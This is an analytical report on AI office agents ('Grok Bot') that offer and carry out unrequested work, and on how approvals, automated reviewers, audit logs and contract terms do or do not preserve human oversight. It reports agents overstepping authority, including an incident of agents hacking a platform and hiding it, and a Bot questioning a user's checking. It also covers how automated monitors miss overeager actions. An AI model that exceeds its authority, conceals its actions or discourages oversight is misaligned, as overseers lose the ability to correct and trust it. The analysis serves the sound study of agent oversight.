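Suppose a Team Bot posts in the sales channel that Acme's renewal date looks wrong and offers to correct it. If Priya replies "yes, go ahead", she most likely becomes the person who asked, so she would get the card. She doesn't have to be responsible for Acme, because anyone in the channel can give a Team Bot work. If the owner shared the Bot with the whole organisation, this can by default include people in the company's Slack workspace who aren't on its Grok Bot team. The first person to accept an offer could therefore be the only one able to approve the actions that follow.

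If the Bot starts work before anyone replies, there may be nobody who can answer an approval card. SpaceXSI mentions this possibility only when describing an administrator's setting. Team Bots "in chats where nobody can answer an approval" run without Auto Review unless an administrator enforces it. xAI doesn't say which chats these are. If they include a Slack channel where the Bot started a job on its own, unrequested work would be checked less there than requested work. A personal Bot is safer in this respect, because if nobody answers a card for its background work, the card expires and the action doesn't happen.

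An Enterprise administrator can close this gap by enforcing Auto Review. If Auto Review then refuses an action and nobody is available to ask, no card appears, according to Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export Wire Reference*. The refusal presumably stands. Self-serve Team plans don't include the enforcement setting.

### What administrators can control

Most of the stronger controls require an Enterprise plan, and several do nothing until an administrator sets them up.

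| Control | Plan | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Rules | Team and Enterprise | None written | Gives every member's Bots instructions, but doesn't block actions |
| Enforced Auto Review | Enterprise | Off | Stops members from switching Auto Review off |
| Team Auto Review rules | Enterprise | None written | Adds "Ask first" and "Allow automatically" rules for everyone, while enforcement is on |
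| Network policy | Enterprise | Every destination allowed | Limits what the cloud computers can reach |
| Audit logs | Enterprise | No switch documented | Record new Bots, access changes, routines and other administrative events |
| Action Recording | Enterprise | Off | Records what Bots do and keeps it for 90 days |
| Inference hooks (beta) | Enterprise | Not set up | Let the company's own security server check requests to the AI model |
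| Shutting down a member's computer | Enterprise | Used when needed | Stops the member's running Bots but keeps their files |

On a self-serve Team plan, Grok Bot is normally on for every member, and administrators have no switch to turn it off. They can still write Team Rules, restrict who may share Bots, block particular connected apps and stop Bots from running commands on employees' machines. Bots can't use their own email addresses until an administrator allows it. No plan has a separate spending cap for Grok Bot, so an employer who wants to limit spending on work that Bots start unasked has to use the limits on the whole account.

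SpaceXSI lists no control for the primary Bot's check-ins or offers, even on Enterprise. An administrator could write a Team Rule such as "Ask before starting work that nobody requested", but Bots treat Team Rules as guidance. For approvals, xAI recommends team Auto Review rules and suggests "Ask first" for external email, payments, production deployments and accepting legal terms. Auto Review rules stop applying if the administrator turns enforcement off.

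Administrators can also make exceptions for groups of employees, but these only loosen the controls, except in the case of network policies and extra rules. An employer that wants to enforce Auto Review only for its finance department would have to enforce it for everyone and then exempt the other departments.

Blocking a connected app doesn't block the same service's website, which a Bot can still open in its browser. A network policy that lists permitted destinations also doesn't cover apps that Bots reach through Cursor's servers, unless the administrator turns on another switch. A simpler option lets a company block up to 50 named sites, but SpaceXSI calls it "best effort, not a security boundary" because a Bot can still reach a site by its IP address. None of these settings would stop a Bot from entering the wrong renewal date in a database it is allowed to use.

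An inference hook sends each model request to a security server that the company or a vendor runs. The server can reject the request before it reaches the model. New hooks start in "Shadow mode", which only logs the requests they would have rejected. Hooks check what goes into the model, not the actions that come out, so Auto Review still has to catch cases where a harmless-looking request leads to a bad action.

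Employers can't choose which model Grok Bot uses. It picks one for each request, sometimes from another company, and SpaceXSI gives Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as an example. An employer's list of approved models for Cursor doesn't apply to Grok Bot, and the usage pages don't show which model handled each request.

In an emergency, an administrator can shut down a member's computer, which stops the Bots running on it. The member keeps access, and their next session starts a fresh computer with the same files. xAI doesn't say whether a scheduled routine could also start one. The administrator can keep the Bots from returning by removing the member from the team or turning off Grok Bot for the member's group, and then ending the member's login sessions in the company's sign-in system.

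### Whose name is on the action

A Bot acts as the employee who signed it in and has no identity of its own. If that employee can't open the payroll system, neither can the Bot, and the company doesn't have to manage another set of accounts. SpaceXSI says every action "stays attributable to a named member".

That gives the company someone to contact, but it doesn't establish what the person did. The customer database may record that Dana changed Acme's contract whether she typed the change, approved it, or was asleep when her Bot made it. Some databases also record which connected app made a change, and that would help. But if the Bot used the website in its browser, the entry would probably look much like one Dana made herself.

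Team-managed connectors are an exception. They may use a team login or a service account (an account that belongs to software instead of a person), so the connected app's log might not include any employee's name. Administrators can also let a Bot's Managers share their own logins with everyone who uses the Bot, though this is off by default. When it is on, a change that Priya requests can appear under the name of a Manager who had no part in it.

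Other companies give the agent its own account. When Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, works in a shared channel, it normally uses a service account that the customer created for it, so the connected app's log can show which changes Claude made. If the task needs an employee's personal connection, though, the app records the action under that employee's name, as with Grok Bot.

Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes an audit trail that attributes actions to the agent that performed them and, where applicable, to the user who authorised them. This is better for accountability than recording only a service account, which may show that software made a change but not who allowed it, or only the employee's name, which may lead an investigator to blame someone for a change they never saw.

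Good records matter all the more to customers because Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* exclude most of the provider's liability for what Bots do.

### Can the log show that the Bot had the idea?

Action Recording keeps an entry for each tool a Bot uses, each command it runs and each message it sends. These entries don't appear on the page where administrators read the audit log. To receive them, the employer has to set up OpenTelemetry Export, which sends them in a standard format to a system the employer runs. Without the export, Cursor may hold 90 days of records that the employer has no documented way to read.

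The most useful field for tracing initiative is "initiated_by", which records the source of a turn (one stretch of a Bot's work). The source can be a user's typed message or voice call, another Bot, a routine, or a subagent (a helper that the Bot starts for part of a task). The field works well for standing instructions because an investigator can see that a routine started the work.

It works much less well for offers. Cursor lists no value for a primary Bot's check-in. The field is blank when the system starts a turn, such as when a Slack message wakes a Bot, and check-ins are probably blank too. But a blank doesn't prove that the Bot acted on its own, because the field is also missing from older versions of Grok Bot and from most entries that Cursor's servers record directly, including calls to hosted connectors.

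If Dana accepts an offer by typing "yes", the work that follows probably counts as started by a user, because her message started that turn. But someone who looked only at that turn would conclude that Dana had requested the work, when the Bot had proposed it earlier.

A field for the original proposal would fix this. Cursor already gives each approval an identifier that links the Bot's request, the wait and the person's answer. A similar identifier could link a proposal to its acceptance and to every action that follows.

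Anthropic has a related feature for Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that one identifier links every event that follows from a single user prompt. The log also records whether the user approved an action, rejected it, or had already allowed it to run automatically. This makes it easier to trace a request to its results, but the identifier alone wouldn't show that a prompt was a reply to the agent's own idea.

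Grok Bot's log also records whether a person, Auto Review or a company's own check allowed an action, but it has no separate field for the approver. Cursor says that only a Bot's owner answers its cards, so the user named on the entry must be the approver. That reasoning holds for a personal Bot, but it conflicts with the Slack rule that the person who made the request must answer the card. For a Team Bot, an investigator shouldn't assume that the named user approved the action.

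Some log entries are easy to misread. In an example from Cursor's *OpenTelemetry Export*, Auto Review requires a person's approval for a command, and the log records this decision as "denied". The user then allows the command on a card, and it runs. Someone who read only the first entry would think the command never ran. The opposite can happen with email. If a person refuses to let the Bot send a message, the email tool's entry can still read "success" because the tool successfully returned the refusal to the Bot. The investigator also has to read the separate decision entry.

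### Investigating a wrong customer record

Suppose that on 2 November Dana's primary Bot notices that Acme's last two contracts each ran for a year. It asks her whether to change Acme's renewal term from monthly to annual in the customer database. She types "yes", and the Bot makes the change through a connector that uses her login. But the annual contracts covered only one of Acme's offices. On 1 March Dana's company bills Acme for a full year, Acme complains, and an investigator has to find out what happened.

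#### On a self-serve Team plan

The investigator would probably start with the customer database. If it keeps a history, that history should show the old and new terms, the time of the change and Dana's name. Grok Bot's usage page can show spending but not this action, and the plan includes neither audit logs nor Action Recording.

The best evidence is Dana's chat with her Bot, which should contain the offer, her reply and some record of the Bot using the database. Administrators can't open an unshared Bot, so the investigator needs Dana to show them the chat. If she does, they can probably settle the matter in a few minutes, even without a central log.

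The investigator's job is much harder if the chat is gone. Dana might have deleted the Bot, or reset the conversation after an error, which clears its history. Administrators can also delete a Bot, even though they can't read its chats. An administrator who deletes the Bot to prevent further mistakes would erase the conversation that explains this mistake, so it would be better to first ask Dana to pause the Bot's routines and save a copy of the chat.

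The investigator could also ask Dana to question the Bot, which may remember the change because resetting a chat doesn't erase its memory. But SpaceXSI warns that memory isn't a substitute for an authoritative source, and a language model can give a plausible but false reason for a past action. Without the chat or a helpful database entry, the investigator may know that the change was made through Dana's account but not whether she made it herself.

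#### On an Enterprise plan with recording on

The 90-day copy from 2 November expires around 31 January, so it is gone by 1 March. The investigator can then use the recorded actions only if the company was already exporting them and kept its own copy. Turning on the export after the complaint doesn't recover the earlier actions, because Cursor doesn't send records from before the company set up the export.

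If the export was running, the main entries would probably look like this:

| Entry | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The Bot's message to Dana | That the Bot wrote to her, and when | The words of the offer and, most likely, what started the check-in |
| The decision on the change | Whether Auto Review allowed it or Dana answered a card | The text of any card and Auto Review's reasons |
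| The call to the customer database | Which database tool the Bot used, and whether it worked | Which customer it changed, and the old and new values |

The standard entries show that the Bot, not Dana, operated the database. Their timing suggests that the Bot wrote to her first. But they don't include the text of that message, so they can't prove that the Bot suggested the change. The message could have been an offer, a daily summary or a question about something else.

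To find out who had the idea, the company would have needed to export conversation content as well. This export is off by default and must be turned on both for the whole team and for the system receiving the data. It then includes the user's messages and the Bot's responses. The log can link a Bot's message to the entry for sending it, and so to the turn in which the Bot wrote it. If the exported conversation shows the offer followed by Dana's "yes", the investigator has good evidence of whose idea it was.

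A third setting, called Tool I/O, adds what the Bot sent to the database and what the database returned. It stays off even when the company turns on message content. In this case, it would show that the Bot selected Acme and entered "annual". Cursor keeps at most 8 KiB (a few pages of text) from each side of a call, which should be enough for a small change.

The result would be worse if the Bot had used the database's website instead of a connector, because the log would contain the page's address and title and the number of clicks and keystrokes, but not what the Bot typed. Tool I/O doesn't yet cover work done through a website. The investigator could compare the time of the visit with the database's own history, and a close match would be fairly convincing.

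An Enterprise company may also have deleted some of the evidence. Administrators can set Grok Bot to erase messages after 30 to 365 days, and members get no warning. With a 90-day limit, Dana's chat from November would be gone by March. Companies often have good privacy reasons to delete old messages, but they should choose the limit with mistakes that unfold over months, like this one, in mind.

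If a Team Bot had made the same offer in a Slack channel, the investigator might not need these logs to find out whose idea it was. On either plan, colleagues could read the offer and the reply in the thread, unless the company had deleted its old Slack messages. The database entry could be less helpful than in Dana's case, because the Bot might have used a service account or a Manager's shared login.

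Even the fullest export might not show the investigator why the Bot concluded that the change was right. It may have read only one office's contracts, or relied on a colleague's remark in its memory. An inference hook could help, because through it the company's security server receives the material that Grok Bot is about to give the model. If the server kept a copy from 2 November, the investigator could check which contracts the model had been given when the Bot made the offer.

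## Whether approval amounts to human oversight

Dana approved the change to Acme's contract, and Acme still got the wrong bill. Her Bot had given her the chance to prevent the mistake, but she only said yes.

Human oversight means that people can understand what an agent is doing, and can prevent, stop or correct it in time. xAI hasn't published a formal argument that approval provides this, but its announcements and guides suggest one:

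1. A Bot offers to do a piece of work before it does it.
2. The steps with serious consequences come back to a person.
3. That person understands what the Bot is proposing.
4. The person can refuse, or can stop the Bot in time.

If all of this is true, people stay in control. This argument works well for a single email held as a draft, but it is much weaker when one person has to answer hundreds of proposals. It also doesn't address who chooses what to propose.

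### Whether the Bot offers first

TMTPost reports that the primary Bot asks whether the user wants help and starts only after they agree. But in xAI's own examples, some Bots come back with drafts that nobody clearly requested. xAI could reply that a private draft changes nothing outside the chat and that the user can delete it, which is a good answer as far as customers and colleagues are concerned.

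But a finished draft also changes what Dana is deciding. If the Bot asks whether to write to Acme, she has to think about whether Acme should hear from her this week. If it shows her a polished email, she will probably look for mistakes in it, and she may never consider phoning instead.

An offer also lacks the protection of limits written into a user's request. "The strongest boundary is the one in the request itself," according to SpaceXSI's security guide. In the guide's sample request, the user asks a Bot to reconcile advertising data and draft a budget change, but forbids it to alter the campaign or write to the agency. The Bot must also show the current value, the proposed value and the expected effect before it asks for approval. When a Bot proposes the work, there is no such request, so these limits exist only if the Bot includes them in its offer or the user adds them when accepting.

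### Whether the serious steps reach a person

The Bot often decides which steps are serious enough to need approval. In the August launch post, SpaceXAI wrote that Bots in a group chat "only pull you in for judgment calls". But a Bot that misunderstands a problem may also fail to see that it needs a person's judgment.

xAI's best reply is that the Bot isn't the only judge. Auto Review is a separate model, users can write "Ask first" rules, and a Gmail draft waits by default however confident the Bot is. For email this reply is convincing. For most other actions, it depends on how often Auto Review misses something, and xAI has published no figures.

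The closest public evidence is about another product, Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks the agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions and decides which to block. Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

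| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's work | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions the feature was supposed to remove.

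The middle row is the most relevant to unrequested work. It covers actions Anthropic calls "overeager", in which the agent was trying to help but took initiative the user hadn't authorised. The reviewer missed about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher than the test suggests, because Anthropic collected only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, which leaves out any that nobody noticed.

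None of this shows how often Auto Review makes mistakes. It covers different work and may be more or less accurate. Anthropic's reviewer also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the company has since released stronger models.

The reason for the misses probably applies to Auto Review better than the percentages do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite other people's work. Auto Review would have the same problem with Dana's "yes" to "Shall I sort out Acme?"

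Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also hides the agent's tool results. The reviewer did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic included both. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

This arrangement suits Claude Code because its users normally begin with a request in their own words. It would work less well when a primary Bot offers to do something, because the user may have written only "yes".

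Anthropic also has a strict rule that anything the agent chooses to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a remark such as "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. The rule covers only actions that reach the reviewer, and reading files and editing inside the user's project go ahead without review. A similar rule in Grok Bot would greatly strengthen the promise to "offer" first.

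### Whether people understand what they approve

SpaceXSI tells customers that nobody should approve an action if they can't identify its target or effect. This is sensible advice, but people can still approve actions without following it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests. The company describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve.

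The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. If 2% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would accept 98%, so someone who accepted 93% would have refused some good ones. Judging how careful people are requires knowing the share of bad requests they refuse, which Anthropic didn't report. An employer could measure it by planting a few harmless but clearly wrong proposals among the real ones.

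Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often than new users do. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and through its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share was above 40% for people with 750 sessions or more, according to a summary from jc-aiwiki.

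Trust is only one possible reason for the increase. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may have changed the settings as they learned the product because they preferred more independence. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by February, a person had to start about five a day, so the experienced group consists of very heavy users, who may have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning.

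According to jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupted Claude more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. Digital Watch reported that they step in more often when something seems unusual, while The Decoder wrote that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but stayed low.

The increase in interruptions is the best evidence that people who stop approving each step still pay attention, since inattentive people would probably interrupt less. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, although harder tasks or more mistakes by Claude could also explain the increase.

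Someone has to be present to watch for trouble. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, Claude usually works for only about 45 seconds before it stops and the user can respond. The very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A Bot that prepares work overnight is more like those rare cases than the typical one. Programmers can also test what Claude wrote and restore an earlier version if it fails, but Dana has no automatic test for whether a customer should get a discount.

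### An illustration with 500 and 2,000 proposals

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the volume of proposals and a person's attention combine.

Suppose Bots send a manager 500 proposals, 2% of which are bad, and she catches 60% of the bad ones. Her company then gives the Bots more to do, so she has to answer 2,000 proposals. She reads each one less carefully and catches only 30% of the bad ones.

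| | 500 proposals | 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals, at 2% | 10 | 40 |
| Share she catches | 60% | 30% |
| Bad proposals she refuses | 6 | 12 |
| Bad proposals she approves | 4 | 28 |

She refuses twice as many bad proposals as before, so she may feel more useful as a reviewer. But the number she approves by mistake has risen sevenfold, to 28. She would have approved 16 of those even if she had read as carefully as before, and the other 12 are due to less careful reading.

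The Bots might improve, but the share of bad proposals would have to fall from 2% to below 0.3% before she was back to four mistakes. Only about one proposal in 350 would then be bad, which would make it even harder for her to stay alert.

xAI could also point out that Auto Review checks the actions as well. If it missed 17% of the bad ones, like Anthropic's reviewer, and its mistakes had nothing to do with the manager's, only about five of the 28 would get through both checks. That would be a big improvement. But the two sets of mistakes are probably related. A vague proposal that sounds as if somebody has already agreed to it could fool both the person and the model, and a wrong contract term may look harmless to either.

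### Whether people can stop a Bot in time

Users can easily refuse a request by pressing "Deny" or, if it is a background request, by letting it expire. This is probably the strongest part of the argument for approval, because a user who isn't paying attention blocks background actions by default.

Stopping work already in progress is harder, because someone has to notice the problem first. In Bowie and Hopkinson's case, the Bot cleared 204 customer tickets in about ten minutes, or roughly one every three seconds. If the batch had contained a mistake and the engineer had taken a minute to spot it and type "Stop now", the Bot would have cleared about 20 more tickets. SpaceXSI also points out that an approval controls only the proposed action, "not work already completed".

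A Bot must also respond when somebody tells it to stop. Microsoft has made this a central requirement of a draft code for its own models, published on 14 September and described in Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any breach of the code as a failure.

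This last requirement addresses the worry that an AI agent will go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. xAI's marketing emphasizes finishing more. In the launch post, Roman from the product team praised Grok Bot for getting from "90% done" to "100% done", where other AI stops just short. Under Microsoft's code, an agent without permission for the last 10% would do better to leave the job unfinished. An approval card can also leave a Grok Bot job unfinished, so the two companies might well agree about a particular email or payment, though they differ more in what they advertise.

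Microsoft's code was still a draft in September. The company planned six weeks of public comment. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it would then use the code to train its models. Until somebody tests those models, the code is evidence only of how Microsoft wants its AI to behave.

Suleyman called the matter urgent because of an incident in July, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. He competes with OpenAI, but the incident does expose an assumption in the argument for approval, namely that a Bot will describe its proposed work honestly. An agent that hid what it was doing could get approval for one thing and do another. Nothing in the published material suggests that a Grok Bot has behaved this way.

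An Enterprise administrator still has some protection, because they can shut down a member's cloud computer without the Bot's cooperation. Telling the Bot "Stop now" may be less dependable, because the instruction reaches it as a chat message.

### xAI's case for watching less

Grok Bot's designers made the Bot's computer less prominent because a permanent view of it beside the conversation encouraged people to supervise. SpaceXAI's September design essay also described problems with three other layouts: a floating window covered the conversation, a full-screen view replaced it, and a view that opened on top of the app made the Bot's workspace seem like an interruption.

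The designers also tried a short written description of what the Bot was doing, but once people could see one step, they wanted to see the rest. The company's user research suggested that they mainly wanted to be sure the Bot hadn't stalled or gone off course. xAI settled on an avatar that moves while the Bot works, and users can hover over it to see the current action. xAI also considered dashboards, assignment boards and explicit controls for passing work between Bots, but decided that each would give the user more to manage. The essay concludes that "the interface should ask less of the person" as agents take on more.

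There is a good argument for sparing users trivial decisions. Watching software click through a website is tedious, and someone who watches all of it saves little time by delegating. The manager in the illustration makes more mistakes because she has too much to check. If xAI can spare her the trivial decisions, she may pay more attention to the serious ones.

Anthropic's research gives the argument some support. In the text that The Greek Courier reposted, Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI also argue that AI can already do more than people ask of it. All these companies sell AI, so they benefit when customers delegate more. An agent that can finish a long task also may not know which tasks its user would want.

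xAI's reasoning is weakest on reassurance. Users wanted to know whether the Bot was still working and whether it was on the right track, but the moving avatar shows only that it is still working. The avatar presumably moves the same way whether the Bot is preparing Acme's quote from last year's prices or from the right ones. Users can open the preview to check, but the designers chose a layout that gives them less reason to look.

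In the launch post's testimonials, a salesperson named Bennett felt two to three times more efficient "without me verifying and reviewing". Bennett had shown the Bot a workflow once and now trusted it "to run forever". Part of the efficiency gain comes from giving up oversight, because Bennett no longer spends time checking the work.

Emma, who stopped checking on her Bots every 15 minutes, recalled that they had asked her why she asked so many questions. xAI presents this as an amusing story about micromanagement, and it may be one, but an agent that makes its user feel awkward about checking could weaken oversight without breaking any rule. Managers also check on new employees less after a few good months, but by then they have usually seen the results. Neither testimonial mentions reviewing a sample of the Bot's work.

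### Who sets the agenda

Even if approval works perfectly and a user controls everything her Bot does, the Bot can still choose what she thinks about. Suppose that on Monday, Dana's primary Bot offers to chase Acme's quote, tidy the customer database and prepare Friday's slides. She considers each offer carefully, accepts two and refuses one. Meanwhile, another customer is preparing to leave but has stopped writing to her, so the Bot finds no unanswered email or missed deadline to bring to her attention.

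A Bot can notice only what appears in the applications it can read, and it will probably offer mostly jobs it can do itself. It is therefore much more likely to offer to answer an email or complete a record than to suggest that Dana advise a junior colleague. If she spends more of her day answering these offers, she could spend less of it on work that leaves no digital trace.

A coordinating Bot also affects which problems the user hears about. If it wrongly treats a disagreement between two Bots as routine, it won't send her a proposal that she could refuse.

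xAI has a reasonable reply. Dana's inbox, her calendar and her loudest colleagues set much of her agenda before she had a Bot, and they didn't do it especially well. The Bot may raise something important that she would have forgotten. According to TMTPost, it also takes her goals and priorities into account, so she can influence what it looks for. And she can still assign any work she likes.

The reply succeeds for a person who keeps using that freedom, but the risk is greater for someone who gradually stops looking for work and waits for the next offer. Dana's chat keeps a record of the proposals she refuses but not of work the Bot never proposes, so she has no easy way to discover its blind spots. She could write down her own priorities before opening the app on Monday and compare them with the Bot's offers. If the customer who went quiet is on her list but never among the Bot's offers,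 she has found an omission that she would not have seen by reviewing approval cards.

### Limits in advance and checks afterwards

An employer can control a Bot by approving each action, by deciding beforehand what it can access, or by reviewing its work afterwards. In the September enterprise post, SpaceXAI presented the last two as the way to "govern Bots at scale".

| | Approving each action | Setting limits in advance | Checking afterwards |
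|---|---|---|---|
| When people decide | Just before the action | Before any work begins | After the work |
| Works best against | A wrong recipient or amount that the card shows | A whole kind of action, such as payments | Mistakes that recur |
| Fails when | There are too many requests, or the card doesn't show the problem | The harmful action is within the limits | Nobody can undo the harm, or nobody kept records |
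| Example in Grok Bot | An email waiting as a draft | No saved payment card | Action Recording |

Anthropic has argued against rules that would require a person to approve every action. According to Blockchain News, it reasons that such rules would create friction without making agents safer, because experienced users develop more efficient ways to monitor them. Anthropic wants the industry to invest instead in monitoring agents after release. Its data support the point about friction but don't establish that approval has no safety benefit, since neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how much harm people prevented.

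A limit works as well on a Bot's thousandth task as on its first, while a person approving each action may get tired. A Bot with no payment card, for example, can't spend money on any task. SpaceXSI points out that the network policy doesn't depend on a model's judgment either. But a limit that allows a type of action allows both right and wrong actions of that type. If Dana's Bot is allowed to edit contract terms, it can enter "annual" when the answer is "monthly".

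The best arrangement probably combines these methods according to how easily people can undo a mistake. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the user's project without review because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits. Commands, web requests and work outside the project go to the automated reviewer. When a user switches the mode on, the software cancels some broad permissions they granted earlier, because those would let the most dangerous commands skip review. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude stops and a person has to step in.

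An office could let Bots edit documents that keep a version history, and require individual approval only for outgoing email, payments and contract terms. Suppose that 500 of the manager's 2,000 proposals are hard to undo, the other 1,500 are easy to undo, and 2% of each group are bad. If she reviews only the 500 and her catch rate recovers to 60%, she approves four bad actions that are hard to undo, down from seven when she tried to review everything. But all 30 bad actions that are easy to undo now go through, up from 21, so the total rises from 28 to 34.

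That is a good trade only if somebody finds the reversible mistakes while they are still easy to reverse. Each month, the manager could closely check a random sample of the 1,500. With a sample of 100, she has about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 30 mistakes. She would expect to find only two, but those might reveal a pattern that leads her to the others, such as a Bot misreading contracts that cover a single office.

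She can take the sample only if the company has kept records, either from Action Recording or in the version histories of the documents and databases.

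## Who answers for work nobody requested

If the manager finds an irreversible payment in her monthly sample, her company will want to know who authorised it, who could have prevented it, and who bears the loss. These can be three different parties. For example, the company may have to pay for something that none of its staff wanted and that the software's developer was best placed to prevent.

### What customers accept in the Grok Bot Terms

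The Grok Bot Terms are part of a contract between the customer and the provider, meaning whichever company supplies Grok Bot under the customer's main agreement. If an employer subscribes, the employer is the customer and its staff are users.

By accepting the terms, the customer authorises whatever it or its users have requested, approved, configured or permitted. Cursor counts among these any actions that Grok Bot "initiates autonomously within the scope of access, permissions, and authority" that they granted. Under this contract, then, granting access can authorise a task that nobody requested. Suppose an employee connects a Bot to a supplier's website to download invoices. Months later, the Bot detects that paper is running low and orders more. Nobody asked for paper, but the provider can argue that the customer authorised the order in advance by giving the Bot a login that can place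 one.

People usually distinguish between having access and having permission. A neighbour who has your key to water the plants doesn't have permission to sell your sofa. The customer could similarly argue that a Bot told only to download invoices had no authority to buy anything, since the clause mentions "authority" as well as access. But Cursor doesn't define "authority", and it makes the customer solely responsible for deciding how much each Bot has. The argument would be much stronger if the Bot's job description explicitly banned purchases.

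Even then, the customer might not get its money back. The liability clause makes the customer solely responsible for a Bot's actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized". The customer would therefore bear the loss even if a Bot exceeded its authority, unless the provider's gross negligence (roughly, an extreme lack of care rather than ordinary carelessness) or wilful misconduct directly caused it. The clause doesn't remove the provider's duties over personal data, and courts may refuse to enforce parts of it where local law limits such disclaimers.

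The terms also give approval a smaller role than the product guides do. SpaceXSI writes in its security guide that approvals "keep consequential actions under the member's control". Under the terms, approval and automated review are "provided as aids only", and the provider isn't liable for an action they fail to prevent. The customer must use "appropriate human review" before a Bot makes payments, accepts legal commitments, deletes data or writes to outsiders. Cursor doesn't define "appropriate". A customer who saves a payment card and lets a Bot check out without separate approval may not be meeting this requirement.

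There is a reasonable case for making the customer responsible for most of this work. The customer chooses which accounts to connect and knows which contracts matter, while the provider can't judge whether a company needs more paper. The case is weaker for work that a Bot comes up with on its own. There is no documented setting to turn off check-ins, so the customer is responsible for initiative that it can limit only indirectly, mostly by withholding access.

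### People who never accepted the terms

The terms bind only the customer and the provider. A supplier, a client whose file leaks, or a stranger who gets a phone call from a Bot hasn't agreed to them.

For phone calls, for example, the terms make the customer the "caller of record". The customer may call only people who have agreed to hear from it, and must cover the provider's costs if a call leads to a claim. If a Bot phones someone who never agreed, telemarketing law determines whether that person can sue, and whom. The customer's promise to cover costs only settles who pays in the end, and if the customer has gone bankrupt, the provider could still have to pay.

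The same applies to statutory duties. An employer that breaks discrimination law through a Bot can't answer the employee's claim by pointing to its contract with the Bot's provider. The provider can't use that contract to cancel its own statutory duties either.

### US law on electronic agents

The main American rules on contracts made by software predate today's AI agents. They come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws and enacted by nearly every state. In Massachusetts, the General Court's *Section 14* repeats the model's central rule word for word.

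The model law defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. Grok Bot seems to fit this definition. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. A company therefore can't escape a contract merely by showing that none of its staff looked at it.

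The commissioners reasoned that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The intention to make a contract comes from how people program and use the machine. In one of their examples, a company programs its computer to order goods when inventory data meets certain conditions, and the resulting purchase order counts as the company's own act.

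That company chose the conditions, as a user does when setting up a routine. A primary Bot that decides for itself that a contract needs renewing is a harder case. The commissioners anticipated something like it in 1999, when they wrote that AI might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. So a court would probably treat a Bot as an electronic agent, but the company wouldn't necessarily have to honour every deal the Bot made.

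Section 14 states only that a contract "may" come about this way and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. A court could still ask whether the other side had good reason to think the Bot could commit the company, or whether somebody had made a mistake. The model law also applies only if both sides agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from their behavior.

A special rule covers mistakes made by people but not by Bots. Suppose a buyer types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated website, and the site offers no chance to correct the order. The buyer can cancel by promptly reporting the error and returning the goods without having benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right through its own terms. If a company's Bot chooses 1,000 by itself, the company usually has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less certain.

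### A renewal at double the price

Omar manages the office of an American company that leases its printers for $12,000 a year. On Wednesday his primary Bot notices that the lease ends on Friday and asks, "Shall I renew the printer contract?" Omar replies "yes" without opening the new terms. The Bot uses his login on the supplier's website to accept a renewal at $24,000, which nobody notices until the invoice arrives.

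#### Who authorised it

The provider can treat Omar's approval of the renewal as the company's, because he is a user. The supplier can probably do the same if Omar normally handles such contracts, or if the company has let suppliers believe that he does. An internal $15,000 limit on his spending might not help the company if the supplier didn't know about it.

His manager could reasonably disagree with both of them. Omar agreed to renew the lease but not to pay double, and under the company's rule he had no power to agree to that price.

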